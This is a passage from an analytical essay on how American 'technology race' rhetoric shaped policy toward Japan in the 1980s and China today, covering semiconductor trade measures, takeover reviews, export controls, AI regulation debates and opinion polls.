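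Members kept funding SEMATECH after the subsidy ended, at higher levels than before, which suggests that they found it worthwhile but does not show that they would have started it without public money. Irwin and Klenow's study also does not show whether SEMATECH revived the industry. They warned against giving it the credit, because the dollar was falling at the same time, the trade agreement was limiting competition, and memory chips were becoming a less important part of the market.

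### What each explanation predicts

These and other explanations of the American recovery make different predictions about its timing and about which chips should have recovered.

| Explanation | When the gains should come | Where they should appear | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price floors | From late 1986 | DRAMs and EPROMs | The American firms that had left DRAMs stayed out |
| The 20% target | Gradually, by 1991 | Sales in Japan, in any kind of chip | The foreign share rose from 8.5% in 1986 to 20.2% at the end of 1992 |
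| SEMATECH | Early 1990s, once its research reached factories | Chips that sell on cheap, reliable manufacturing, including DRAMs | The timing fits, but DRAMs did not recover |
| Microprocessors | Late 1980s onwards, as computer sales grew | Chips that depend on clever design | Both the timing and the products fit |
| Korean entry | Late 1980s onwards | Japanese losses in DRAMs, with no American gain | Samsung overtook Toshiba as the largest DRAM maker |
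| Strong yen | 1986 to 1988 | All chips, above all standard ones that sell on price | Japan's share kept rising until 1988 |
| Japan's slump | From about 1991 | Sales to Japanese buyers | The timing fits the change of leader |

The price floors did not bring the DRAM business back. In 1989 seven companies, including Intel and IBM, backed a plan for U.S. Memories, a joint company that would make DRAMs in the United States. The plan collapsed in January 1990, partly because big buyers such as Apple and Sun would not commit to buying its chips. Staying out was sensible, since the memory market was growing more slowly by then and Korean firms were driving prices down.

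The shift towards microprocessors by itself explains a good deal of the American recovery. Irwin reports that sales of microprocessors and similar chips grew by more than 20 per cent a year from 1988 to 1992, against about 7 per cent for memory. Suppose that the two markets start at the same size, and that American firms have 60 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second, or 40 per cent overall. After four years at these growth rates, their overall share is about 44.5 per cent, although their share of each market has not changed. The starting figures are invented, but the example shows how American firms could regain the lead without winning back the market share they had lost.

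Langlois and Steinmueller think that most of the recovery came from abilities that American firms had developed while they dominated the industry, and that luck mattered at least as much as strategy. Japan's success in DRAMs had pushed American firms towards chips that are harder to copy. *Semiconductor Jujitsu*, a summary in The Wilson Quarterly of research by Jeffrey Macher, David Mowery and David Hodges, reports that an MIT commission called the American industry too "fragmented" in 1989, but that this fragmentation helped it to recover.

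The strong yen explains less of Japan's lost lead in chips than it first appears to. It should have helped American firms soon after 1985, but Japan's share of chip sales kept rising for about three years. The exchange rate also made that share look larger, as it did for Japan's manufacturing as a whole.

The best evidence that American policy helped is the 20 per cent target for the foreign share of Japan's chip market. Irwin thinks that MITI's pressure on Japanese buyers, along with greater American sales efforts, probably explains the gradual rise in that share. He finds little support in detailed sales figures for the idea that Japanese buyers had just moved to products in which Americans were strong. The share rose from 13.6 per cent in the autumn of 1989 to 20.2 per cent at the end of 1992. Japan bought roughly a third of the world's chips, so this rise was equal to about two points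 of the world market, whereas American firms had regained about five. The target therefore probably explains part of the recovery, but less than half. The last and steepest part of the rise came when Japan's economy was weak, and by the middle of 1993 the share had fallen back to about 18 per cent.

Supporters of the price floors have a better case when they point to Micron and Intel. Micron might not have survived without the floors, and it is still the only large American maker of DRAMs. Higher EPROM prices may also have given Intel money to spend on microprocessors. If so, computer makers were in effect subsidizing two chip companies, and taxpayers could have done so more openly and probably more cheaply.

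The Defense Science Board task force was right that the United States had lost its lead in DRAMs, but wrong to forecast that microprocessors would follow them abroad. American firms led the world in microprocessors without regaining their lead in DRAMs. How much SEMATECH helped American factories and equipment makers is still an open question, because nobody can observe the same industry without it.

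### How later debates used the episode

Advocates of public support for chips usually say that American policy rescued the industry. *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, credits federal intervention with saving it in the 1980s and calls for a similar effort against new subsidised rivals. In congressional testimony, Charles Wessner said that cooperation between government and industry had "fended off" the challenge, and pointed to large programmes in Asia and Europe. Both cite the recovery as evidence for the policy, although much of the recovery was in products that the price floors did not cover.

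Critics have been selective too. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* used Irwin and Klenow's study to attack the General Accounting Office's favourable verdict on SEMATECH, but the auditors had asked whether the consortium worked well, while the economists had asked whether it needed public money. When the Senate passed a $250 billion industrial policy bill, a forerunner of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the Mercatus Center cited Japan's failed projects as a warning. It discussed high-definition television and the Fifth Generation but left out memory chips, in which Japan had beaten the United States.

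The 1980s are a poor guide to subsidies for building chip factories because Washington then used price floors, a sales target and a research consortium. U.S. Memories came closest to a new national factory, but it failed because it lacked customers, a problem that money for construction would not have solved. Economists are still working out when such subsidies are worthwhile. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) note in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that subsidies can start a wasteful contest between governments but can also benefit other countries when what firms learn spreads across borders.

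The American chip industry demanded tariffs and sales targets against Japan but later opposed the tariffs on China and the limits on sales to Huawei, according to *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (2020), by the trade economist Chad Bown. By then, chip companies had come to depend on sales to China.

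## What race rhetoric did to policy

Governments that warned of losing a technology race also imposed tariffs, obstructed takeovers, restricted exports and paid for chip factories. Officials often wanted these measures already, so the warnings may not have caused them. Race rhetoric could affect policy by putting a neglected matter on the agenda, justifying a measure wanted for other reasons, influencing which technologies a government favours, or overriding competing aims such as regulation.

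If alarm about a rival sets the policy agenda, an old proposal should succeed when alarm is high, even though the facts have hardly changed. If supporters instead use alarm mainly to justify a measure, the measure should match what they wanted before they mentioned the rival.

The United States used similar policy tools against Japan and China, but on very different scales. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2020 that governments had not widely pursued such protectionist policies since the rivalry with Japan.

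| Instrument | Against Japan | Against China |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of foreign takeovers | Exon-Florio amendment, 1988 | Wider reviews under a 2018 law |
| Section 301 tariffs | $300 million of goods, 1987 | Roughly $370 billion of goods, from 2018 |
| Limits on sharing technology | FSX fighter agreement, 1989 | Chip controls, from October 2022 |
| Public money for chipmaking | SEMATECH, about $100 million a year | CHIPS and Science Act, $39 billion for factories |

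### Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild

In October 1986 the Japanese company Fujitsu agreed to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chipmaker, for $200 million. Former Fairchild engineers had founded Intel and several other chip companies, but by the 1980s Fairchild was losing money, and its chief, Donald Brooks, had sought out Fujitsu to rescue it. Fairchild was already foreign-owned. Schlumberger, a French-controlled oil services company, had bought it in 1979 without opposition.

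CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign purchases, could investigate Fujitsu's proposed purchase of Fairchild but not stop it. *The Fairchild Deal* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) describes almost four months of argument among the committee's members. Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, warned, "We could lose the technology race by default." Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige feared that Fujitsu would use Fairchild to sell supercomputers in the United States. The Treasury, the State Department and most of the administration's economists wanted to let the sale proceed. So did Richard Armitage, another senior Pentagon official, who thought Fujitsu would bring new technology to a failing company.

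The security case against selling Fairchild to Fujitsu was weak. Defence contractors bought between 35 and 45 per cent of Fairchild's output, but none of them relied on it as a sole supplier, and it was not directly involved in classified work. One administration official called the security issue "a red herring". The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had a more specific worry. It used supercomputers made by Cray, which bought a vital type of chip from both Fairchild and Fujitsu. The sale would have left Cray dependent on Fujitsu, which made competing supercomputers.

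Opponents had no legal way to block the sale of Fairchild to Fujitsu, so they delayed it by sending objections to the Justice Department's antitrust review. One later admitted that he didn't think there had ever been an antitrust problem. In March 1987 Baldrige attacked the sale in front of reporters, and Fujitsu withdrew five days later. National Semiconductor, whose chief executive had publicly criticised the sale, then bought Fairchild for about half of what Fujitsu had offered.

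Alarm about Japan probably ended Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild, since a French-controlled company had easily bought Fairchild when it was a stronger company. The alarm never persuaded the administration, which stayed divided to the end, but it made the purchase too troublesome for Fujitsu to pursue.

### From Exon-Florio to the 2018 law

The Exon-Florio amendment, named partly after Senator James Exon, who had written to officials about Fairchild, let the president block foreign takeovers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020), the first draft covered threats to "national security and essential commerce". Treasury Secretary James Baker objected, and the administration argued that the wording would extend national security from defence to economics. Partly for this reason, President Reagan vetoed the first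 trade bill that contained the amendment. Congress dropped "essential commerce", and the amendment became law in August 1988. To block a takeover under it, the president must have "credible evidence" that the foreign buyer might harm national security and must find other laws inadequate.

Alarm about Japan helped put foreign takeovers on the agenda, but officials who favoured open investment removed much of the economic argument from the law. Presidents then used the law mainly against Chinese buyers. In 1990 George H. W. Bush ordered a Chinese state aerospace company to give up a Seattle maker of aircraft parts. By February 2020 presidents had blocked five purchases, four of them by Chinese buyers. The other was a bid for the American chip designer Qualcomm by Broadcom, then based in Singapore. Officials feared that a weakened Qualcomm would let Huawei lead in 5G.

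No president blocked a Japanese purchase of an American company until January 2025, when President Biden stopped Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. President Trump let that sale go ahead in June. The number of blocked purchases understates the effect of the president's power to block them, because some buyers withdraw before the president decides.

Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act in 2018 because of concern about Chinese investment in technology companies. Exon-Florio had covered purchases that gave a foreigner control. The new law also covered smaller stakes that brought access to technical secrets or a board seat, and it made some notifications mandatory. Congress added that reviewers could consider whether a buyer came from a "country of special concern" with a declared goal of acquiring critical technology. It named no country, but China had published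 such a goal in Made in China 2025. China's own plan therefore supplied some of the justification that would otherwise have had to come from rhetoric.

### Section 301 returns

The Trump administration also revived Section 301, which Reagan had used for the 1987 tariffs on Japanese goods. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative published a report on Chinese trade practices, in which Ding and Dafoe counted 116 mentions of Made in China 2025.

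The first tariffs, that July, fell mostly on industrial goods, as one would expect from the report. Within months the list included furniture, handbags and seafood. The trade deal of January 2020 contained Chinese promises on intellectual property but did not address Made in China 2025. Its main feature was a Chinese promise to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years.

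Trump wanted to tax foreign countries long before he complained about Chinese technology. In September 1987 he bought full-page newspaper advertisements accusing Japan and other allies of taking advantage of the United States and urging the government to tax them. The technology race therefore looks more like his justification for tariffs than his reason for them. It better explains Biden's tariffs. Biden kept Trump's tariffs and in 2024 raised the rates on Chinese electric cars, batteries and chips, all of which he was subsidising at home.

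### Toshiba and the FSX fighter

From 1949 the United States and its allies, including Japan from the 1950s, kept shared lists of technology that members should not sell to the Soviet bloc. They coordinated these lists through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Toshiba Machine broke the rules by selling the Soviets milling machines for submarine propellers, and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the controllers. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* lists four of the machines, each two storeys high, which cost $17.4 million. Toshiba had refused such orders but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China.

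In June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba's imports. American companies that depended on Toshiba's products then lobbied against the ban, and the industry thought Congress was reconsidering (*Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*, Los Angeles Times, 1987). The Reagan administration also opposed mandatory sanctions. In September 1987 it argued that the real problem was weak national export controls, which allied governments had to fix (Reagan Library, 1987).

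Japan had meanwhile tightened its export law and doubled its number of investigators. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. In 1988 Congress settled for a three-year ban on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, and barred the parent companies only from government contracts. Race rhetoric and anger about the submarines put sanctions on the agenda, but American customers had more influence over how severe the sanctions were.

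In the FSX dispute, the United States applied the methods of Cold War export control to Japan itself. In 1985 Japan decided to develop its own fighter aircraft. American officials, worried about the alliance and lost sales, pressed Japan hard to develop it jointly with the United States. In November 1988 the two governments agreed to base the FSX on the American F-16. Japan would pay for the whole project, including $1.2 billion for development, 40 per cent of which would go to American companies. Critics then complained that Japan was getting American technology too cheaply. Senator John Heinz called the deal a "fire sale", and others feared that Japan would use what it learned to build airliners that competed with Boeing's.

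*The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends* (Daniels, 2024) traces this complaint to 1982, when the General Accounting Office recommended that economic agencies check how military projects with Japan would affect American industry. The Commerce Department wanted to lead the checks, the Pentagon refused, and nothing changed. In early 1989 Commerce tried again under a new secretary, Robert Mosbacher. President Bush made Japan renegotiate, and that April Japan accepted tighter controls on American technology and made clearer promises to share its own.

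Japan's aircraft industry was still no match for Boeing in 1989. The main change since 1982 was political, after years of quarrels over cars, chips and Toshiba. This is good evidence that alarm about a rival can revive a neglected proposal. It is also evidence that alarm can help justify what an agency already wants, because the Commerce Department had wanted a say in such deals all along. Daniels describes the FSX as ideal for the department's "turf war" with the Pentagon.

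Under the controls, the Air Force reviewed more than 10,500 documents about the F-16 and released 92 per cent of them. It withheld 540 and altered another 251 before release. American engineers in Japan had to teach their Japanese colleagues without disclosing anything on the restricted list. Engineers from both countries found the rules too strict.

### Chip controls and chip sales

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make advanced chips. Jake Sullivan described the policy as "a high fence" around "a small yard", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. The limits soon expanded. The first rule covered chips that both calculated and exchanged data with other chips quickly. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its best chip and sold it in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used. In October 2023 the administration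 extended the rule to the H800, and Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20. In December 2024 the administration added restrictions on software, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need.

Much of this growth in export controls was a response to companies finding ways around the rules, and would probably have happened without any race rhetoric. *Hard Then, Harder Now* identifies other pressures. China's government deliberately links civilian and military industry, so almost any technology might help its army. Politicians also compete to look tough on China. A former Biden administration official recalled fighting daily to limit the range of controlled technologies, against pressure from the Defense Department, the armed forces and other agencies. The Cold War controls grew for similar reasons. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers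 that people could buy almost anywhere.

Trump made winning the race his declared goal but did not keep tightening the controls, which suggests that race rhetoric did not determine policy. He restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. By August, weeks after the White House published "Winning the Race", he had allowed them again, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese critical minerals. In December 2025 he went further, agreeing to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. Washington imposed new curbs in November 2026.

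Supporters of selling American chips to Chinese companies also spoke of a race, arguing that the companies would stay dependent on the chips if they could buy them. Since race rhetoric can support either a ban or a sale, it explains Washington's concern about chips much better than its choice of policy.

The rhetoric also gives little evidence of whether export controls work. *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, published by CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argues that technology has spread too widely for the United States to deny rivals meaningful military improvements. It says controls make a rival's weapons costlier and somewhat worse, but not enough to justify the damage to the United States. The CoCom record is a little more favourable to controls. In 1978 the Pentagon official in charge of them estimated that they had contributed to an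 American lead of about two to five years over the Soviet Union in electronics, though he was judging his own programme.

### Europe's measures against China

Britain reversed its policy on Huawei within six months. In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government let the company supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks, on the advice of security experts who thought they could manage the risk. In May the United States barred chipmakers anywhere from using American technology to make Huawei's own chip designs without a licence. British experts concluded that Huawei would have to switch to unfamiliar parts whose security they could not assess. In July the government ordered Huawei's equipment removed from 5G networks by 2027, and expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Conservative MPs had been pressing for a ban, but the experts changed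 their advice because of the American rule.

In a March 2019 paper, the European Commission called China a "systemic rival", as well as a partner for cooperation and an economic competitor in technology. The EU's main defensive measure that month, a system for member states to share information about foreign investments, did not result from this label. The Commission had proposed the system in 2017, after a Chinese company bought the German robot maker Kuka.

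The label did not settle later decisions either. In December 2020 the EU agreed an investment treaty with China in principle. The European Parliament froze it the following May, after China imposed sanctions on some of the Parliament's members in a dispute over human rights in Xinjiang. In February 2019, a month before it used the phrase, the Commission had blocked a merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom. The French and German governments had argued that Europe needed a champion to compete with China's giant state train maker, but the Commission put competition within Europe first.

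The Dutch measures probably matter most to China, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML from sending its best machines to China. In March 2023 it announced licensing for some older models too, in a letter to parliament that named neither China nor ASML. Washington also claims control over foreign machines for advanced chips if they contain any American technology. The Dutch government avoided race rhetoric but still adopted one of the tightest controls on China. American alarm and legal power explain this better than anything Dutch politicians told their own voters.

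### Money for television and for chips

Mosbacher prevailed in the FSX dispute in the spring of 1989 but lost an argument over high-definition television later that year. The American Electronics Association asked for $1.35 billion in grants, loans and guarantees to help American firms catch up with Japan. Mosbacher was sympathetic, but White House advisers thought the government should not choose industries to support, and the administration refused. In 1990 the Pentagon reassigned DARPA's director, Craig Fields, who had been funding high-definition displays. Japan's analogue standard had no future, so the refusal looks wise now, but nobody in the administration could be sure of that in 1989.

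Alarm about Japan was near its height when the television plan was refused, which is strong evidence that alarm alone did not produce policy. The FSX controls cost the Treasury very little, while the television plan required public money and a change of economic doctrine. SEMATECH had won public money two years earlier, but the Pentagon sponsored it and it had a better case that weapons depended on its work.

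Supporters of the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 used competition with China to argue for both chip factories and scientific research. Congress provided $39 billion for the factories at once, on condition that companies taking the money did not substantially expand advanced chipmaking in China. For research it mostly set funding targets, which later budgets missed. In 2024 the National Science Foundation received about $9 billion, against a target of roughly $15.6 billion in the act.

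The chip factories had advantages besides the argument about China. A chip shortage had recently halted car production, the world relied heavily on Taiwan for advanced chips, and companies were ready to build in particular states. Supporters of research could also point to competition with China, but they had no comparable lobby or emergency.

### Which technologies count as strategic

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Oxford, proposed three tests for whether a technology deserves a government's special attention:

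strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

*Importance* is the technology's military or economic usefulness. *Externality* is the extent to which firms or individual armed services, left alone, will ignore costs or benefits to the rest of the country. *Nationalisation* is the extent to which those effects stay in one country rather than spreading to its rivals. Because the formula multiplies the three, a very low score on any of them makes the result low. Machine guns are important, but an army can buy them easily, so they need no special policy. Basic medical research has large benefits that companies cannot capture, but those benefits soon reach other countries.

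Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality. Aircraft engines are an example of the *cumulative* kind, because experience and high costs protect the leaders and discourage private firms from entering. Nineteenth-century railways are an example of the *infrastructure* kind, because they benefited many industries that did not own them. Nitrates in the First World War are an example of the *dependency* kind, because Germany needed them for explosives and the British blockade cut off its imports from Chile, which produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply.

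American lists of critical technologies in the 1980s and early 1990s did badly on these tests. Most focused on importance, the easiest quality to argue for. A federal panel that had to name the critical technologies published no criteria and left the choice to 13 people.

In 1986 Washington persuaded Japan and other countries to limit for five years their exports of machine tools, which cut and shape metal. The main reason was national security rather than industry pressure, since American toolmakers were scattered and poor at lobbying. But the limits covered standard tools that many countries made, and held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing American dependence on Japan. Ding and Dafoe think officials should have concentrated on a few products that Japan dominated, such as machines for grinding ceramics.

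Officials also missed real weaknesses. In November 1988 the clothing company Avtex announced it was closing. It was the only maker of a rayon fibre essential to missiles and rockets, and testing a substitute would have taken longer than existing stocks would have lasted. The government and the aerospace industry hurriedly arranged to keep Avtex open.

The Pentagon knew that software was important, but its weapons used some 400 programming languages and variants. The office responsible for introducing Ada, a standard language, never had a budget above $7 million, and the armed services resisted it. Ada also cut the Pentagon off from commercial software, which was improving faster.

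Race rhetoric probably contributed to these mistakes by directing attention to products in which the rival is winning. Japan was strong in machine tools, but it did not threaten the American lead in software, and nobody thought of rayon as high technology. Ding and Dafoe make these judgements with hindsight, and they admit that their cases illustrate the theory but do not prove it. Japan's later slump also removed much of the danger from its machine tools.

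They also cite an assessment that the lists had "little formal effect" on federal policy. Race rhetoric therefore had less influence on the choice of technologies than the number of lists suggests. Most measures followed a particular complaint or an immediate shortage. Ding and Dafoe think the infrastructure argument matters most for AI, which is a reason to help many industries use AI as well as to protect the companies that build the leading models.

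### China as an argument against regulation

Race rhetoric has also become an argument against regulating AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rival. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and he also warned about authoritarian regimes using AI. That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban said the country might otherwise lose to China.

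The Senate removed the proposed ban on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1 in July. Many of the senators who voted to remove it had spoken of the race, but they also cared about child safety, musicians' rights and their states' powers. In September California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Trump signed three executive orders, on faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI and "woke" AI in government. The first two were clearly connected to competition. The third required agencies to buy only models free of what the administration considered ideological bias, a domestic political aim attached to the race plan. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that companies needed freedom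 from cumbersome rules to win.

Abiri accepts national security as the goal but argues that deregulation does not serve it. He says that to serve it, deregulation would have to create a lasting lead, remove rules that really slow companies down, and bring benefits greater than the dangers. He doubts the lead would last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. He thinks such a short lead does not justify giving up permanent safety rules. His opponents could answer that a short lead is a reason to avoid any delay. The disagreement depends on whether being a few months ahead brings a lasting advantage, for example because AI speeds up AI research. If it does not, a rule that delays companies by a month does little harm.

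His second point is weaker. He cites environmental rules, which sometimes pushed companies to innovate, and firms that say clear rules help them plan. Some AI rules may do the same. But a requirement to test a model for months before release would slow its developer, and the safety benefit would have to justify the delay.

China has had binding rules for public chatbots since 2023, though the argument also tends to assume that it does not regulate AI. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese policy as moving between control and growth, depending partly on how strong Beijing thinks its technology and economy are. Chinese officials who think their country is behind therefore have the same reason to relax the rules as American officials who think theirs is. If each government relaxes its rules because of the other, both may end up with weaker rules than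 either would have chosen alone.

### How officials read DeepSeek

Shuxian Liu and David Widder compared reactions to DeepSeek's R1 in the months after its January 2025 release to study how race claims and policies reinforce each other. They read American government texts, Chinese state media, and discussions on Reddit and Zhihu, its rough Chinese counterpart. The Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek used meant something different in each place.

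| Who | What the chip meant |
|---|---|
| US officials | A leak in the export controls |
| Chinese state media | Proof that the American blockade had failed |
| Reddit users | A question about Nvidia's share price |
| Zhihu users | A sign that China still depended on Nvidia's software |

Liu and Widder argue that people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of the race. American export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to develop its successful R1 model, and a committee of the House of Representatives treated that success as a reason for more controls. Chinese state media took it as evidence that sanctions only push Chinese firms to innovate. American officials also argued for more energy and faster data centre construction, despite R1's efficiency.

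Reddit and Zhihu users are not typical of either country's public, but their discussions show that people who follow the technology closely did not simply repeat the official story. The comparison is good evidence that officials fitted the news to policies they already held, but weaker evidence that their words caused the next policy. Washington told Nvidia about the H20 restriction on 9 April 2025, a week before the House committee published its report on DeepSeek. When Trump lifted the restriction that summer, nothing about DeepSeek's use of Nvidia's chips had changed, but China had begun to limit exports of minerals that American factories needed.

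## How long race rhetoric lasts, and what ends it

Alarm about one country may last a few years or decades, and the idea that the United States is in a technology race may outlive that alarm if people apply it to a new rival. How long each lasts needs separate evidence. Alarm about Japan lasted about fifteen years and ended almost completely in the 1990s, but the idea of a race returned some twenty years later with China as the rival. Presidents also still use the power to block foreign takeovers that Congress gave them when Americans feared Japan.

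### What Americans told pollsters about Japan

Poll results depend heavily on the question. In 1991, 62 per cent of Americans were friendly towards Japan in a poll series tabulated in the Los Angeles Times' *A Sunday in December*. That November, 48 per cent had a favourable view of the country (Gallup 2021). When Gallup asked about feelings towards the Japanese people and accepted "neutral" as an answer, 43 per cent were friendly (Gallup 2016). A trend is therefore reliable only when pollsters repeat the same question.

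In the table, the friendly figures come from the newspaper and the favourable ones from Gallup. Pew Research Center (2013) collected the two trade figures, and the figure on critical threats comes from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1998 Chicago Council Survey*.

| Date | Well disposed towards Japan | Worried about Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 87% friendly | – |
| 1989 | 69% favourable | 63% called its trade unfair |
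| 1990 | 75% friendly | – |
| November 1991 | 48% favourable | 77% saw an economic threat |
| 1995 | about half favourable | 61% backed new import duties |
| 1996 | 65% favourable | – |
| 1998 | – | 45% saw a critical economic threat |
| 2016 | – | 24% saw an economic threat |

Americans worried about Japan's economy before many of them turned against the country. Early in 1989 Gallup interviewed just over 2,000 people, most of whom thought Japan had replaced the United States as the leading economic power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Military Threats Plummets but Nation Worries About Japan*. Japan's economy was only about three-fifths the size of America's. Only 9 per cent named international tensions as America's main problem, down from 22 per cent in 1986. In another 1989 poll, 68 per cent thought Japan's economic threat was more serious than the Soviet military one. The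 Holmes Report (1990), which covers public relations, noted that Americans still kept buying Japanese goods. They bought more than $93 billion worth in 1989, up from $66 billion five years earlier.

Gallup also telephoned about 250 officials, executives, financiers and foreign investors. They were much less worried than the public, and even the Japanese investors did not think Japan was the leading power, according to the poll report on Pew Research Center's website (1989). This weakens the claim that an elite talked the public into fearing Japan, although campaigners such as Clyde Prestowitz and Edward Feigenbaum were a small and unusual part of that elite.

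Public alarm peaked after Japan's crash had begun. Japanese share prices had been falling for nearly two years when 77 per cent of Americans called Japan an economic threat. In the same month, nearly 80 per cent told another pollster that Japanese investment was a serious threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans Favor Curbs on Japanese Imports, Poll Finds* (1991). The following February, seven in ten still saw Japan as a threat, but half thought it was being unfairly blamed for a trade crisis that Americans had caused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public's Views of Japan Mixed, Contradictory* (1992).

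Alarm about Japan faded sooner among leaders than among the public. In 1998 only 14 per cent of the leaders in the Chicago Council survey saw Japanese competition as a critical threat, less than a third of the share among the public. A later Pew Research Center survey found that the share of Americans who called Japanese trade unfair had fallen to 24 per cent.

### What they have said about China

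Americans' opinion of China fell most sharply in 1989 because the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing that June, not because of technology. In Gallup's polls, the share with a favourable view dropped from 72 per cent in March to 34 per cent in August. Opinion of a country therefore reflects much more than fear of losing a race to it.

Silver and Clancy (2026), in *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*, give Pew's long series on American views of China. Pew moved from telephone calls to an online panel in 2020. That spring, 27 per cent of telephone respondents viewed China favourably, compared with 19 per cent of online respondents, so Pew's figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

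| Year | Favourable (Gallup) | Named China as greatest enemy (Gallup) | Favourable (Pew) | Called China an enemy (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 53% | 11% | 38% by telephone | – |
| 2020 | 33% | 22% | 19% | 26% by telephone |
| 2021 | 20% | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| 2023 | 15% | 50% | 14% | 38% |
| 2024 | 20% | 41% | 16% | 42% |
| 2025 | 29% | – | 21% | 33% |
| 2026 | 34% | – | 27% | 28% |

With China, the government was alarmed before the public. In February 2018, Gallup found that more Americans viewed China favourably than at any time since early 1989. The Trump administration was already investigating China's trade practices, and it imposed the first tariffs that July. By February 2020, before the pandemic had reached most Americans, the share who viewed China favourably had fallen by 20 points. Politicians may have persuaded the public, or both may have reacted to what China was doing.

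Americans also thought China was strong long before they thought it was hostile. In 2012, 53 per cent told Gallup that China was the leading economic power, although its economy was about half the size of America's at market exchange rates. That year only 15 per cent called China an enemy, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Overestimating a rival's strength was therefore not enough to cause alarm.

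Hostility toward China has fallen in both parties since 2024. The share of Republicans who call China an enemy dropped from 59 to 44 per cent, and the share of Democrats from 28 to 14. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) attributes the warmer ratings mainly to Democrats and independents, and reports that Democrats worry far more about corruption and threats to democracy at home. YouGov found that 15 per cent of Americans want a more distant relationship with China, down from 33 per cent three years earlier.

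The recent softening in American views of China may last. Only 34 per cent of Generation Z see China's rise as a critical threat, compared with 62 per cent of baby boomers, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* (2026). If people keep their views as they age, alarm will shrink as the older generations die. But an earlier softening did not last. The share of Americans who called China an enemy in Pew's surveys fell from 35 to 25 per cent in early 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. A year later, after a Chinese surveillance balloon had crossed the United States, it had risen to 38 per cent.

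In January 2026, 60 per cent of Americans called China a competitor, up from 50 per cent in 2024. In a poll for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), 47 per cent thought China had already overtaken the United States in power and influence or would do so within five years, yet 62 per cent said their own lives would not get worse if it did. Many Americans seem to believe that their country is in a race with China and losing it, without being very frightened by this.

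### People who took part in both disputes

Donald Trump has made nearly the same complaint about both countries. Truthdig's *Trump, Xi Jinping and the Tariffs* quotes his newspaper advertisement of September 1987, in which he wrote that the Japanese, free of the cost of defending themselves, had "brilliantly managed to maintain a weak yen against a strong dollar". The yen had in fact risen by more than half against the dollar over the previous two years. In 2011 Trump told an audience in Las Vegas that he would put a 25 per cent tax on China. When he announced his candidacy in 2015 he attacked both countries, asking, "When did we beat Japan at anything?" As president he told a reporter that he saw Japan as "interchangeable with China".

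The passage in the advertisement does not mention a race for any technology, so Trump's career is good evidence only that a politician can redirect a trade grievance from one country to another. His audiences also influenced which country he targeted. He tried criticising Japan again in his first campaign, but criticising China worked much better, according to Responsible Statecraft.

Robert Lighthizer held office during both disputes. As deputy trade representative under President Reagan from 1983 to 1985, he negotiated "voluntary" limits on steel exports with Japan and other countries. He then spent about thirty years as a lawyer, often for American steel companies. As Trump's trade representative from 2017 to 2021, he ran the Section 301 investigation of China and negotiated the trade deal of January 2020. Both times he bargained over quantities, first a ceiling on steel from Japan and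 then a minimum on Chinese purchases of American exports.

Lighthizer left Reagan's administration the year before the chip agreement, and steel was not widely seen as the technology of the future. His career shows that methods for pressuring an Asian exporter passed from one dispute to the next, but it is weaker evidence that the idea of a technology race did too.

Among writers on Japan, Prestowitz later warned about China in *The World Turned Upside Down* (2021), whereas Ezra Vogel helped write a 2019 open letter headed "China is not an enemy". The political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had warned of "semiconductor vulnerability" to Japan, turned to a "clash of civilizations" in the 1990s.

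### Why the alarm about Japan ended

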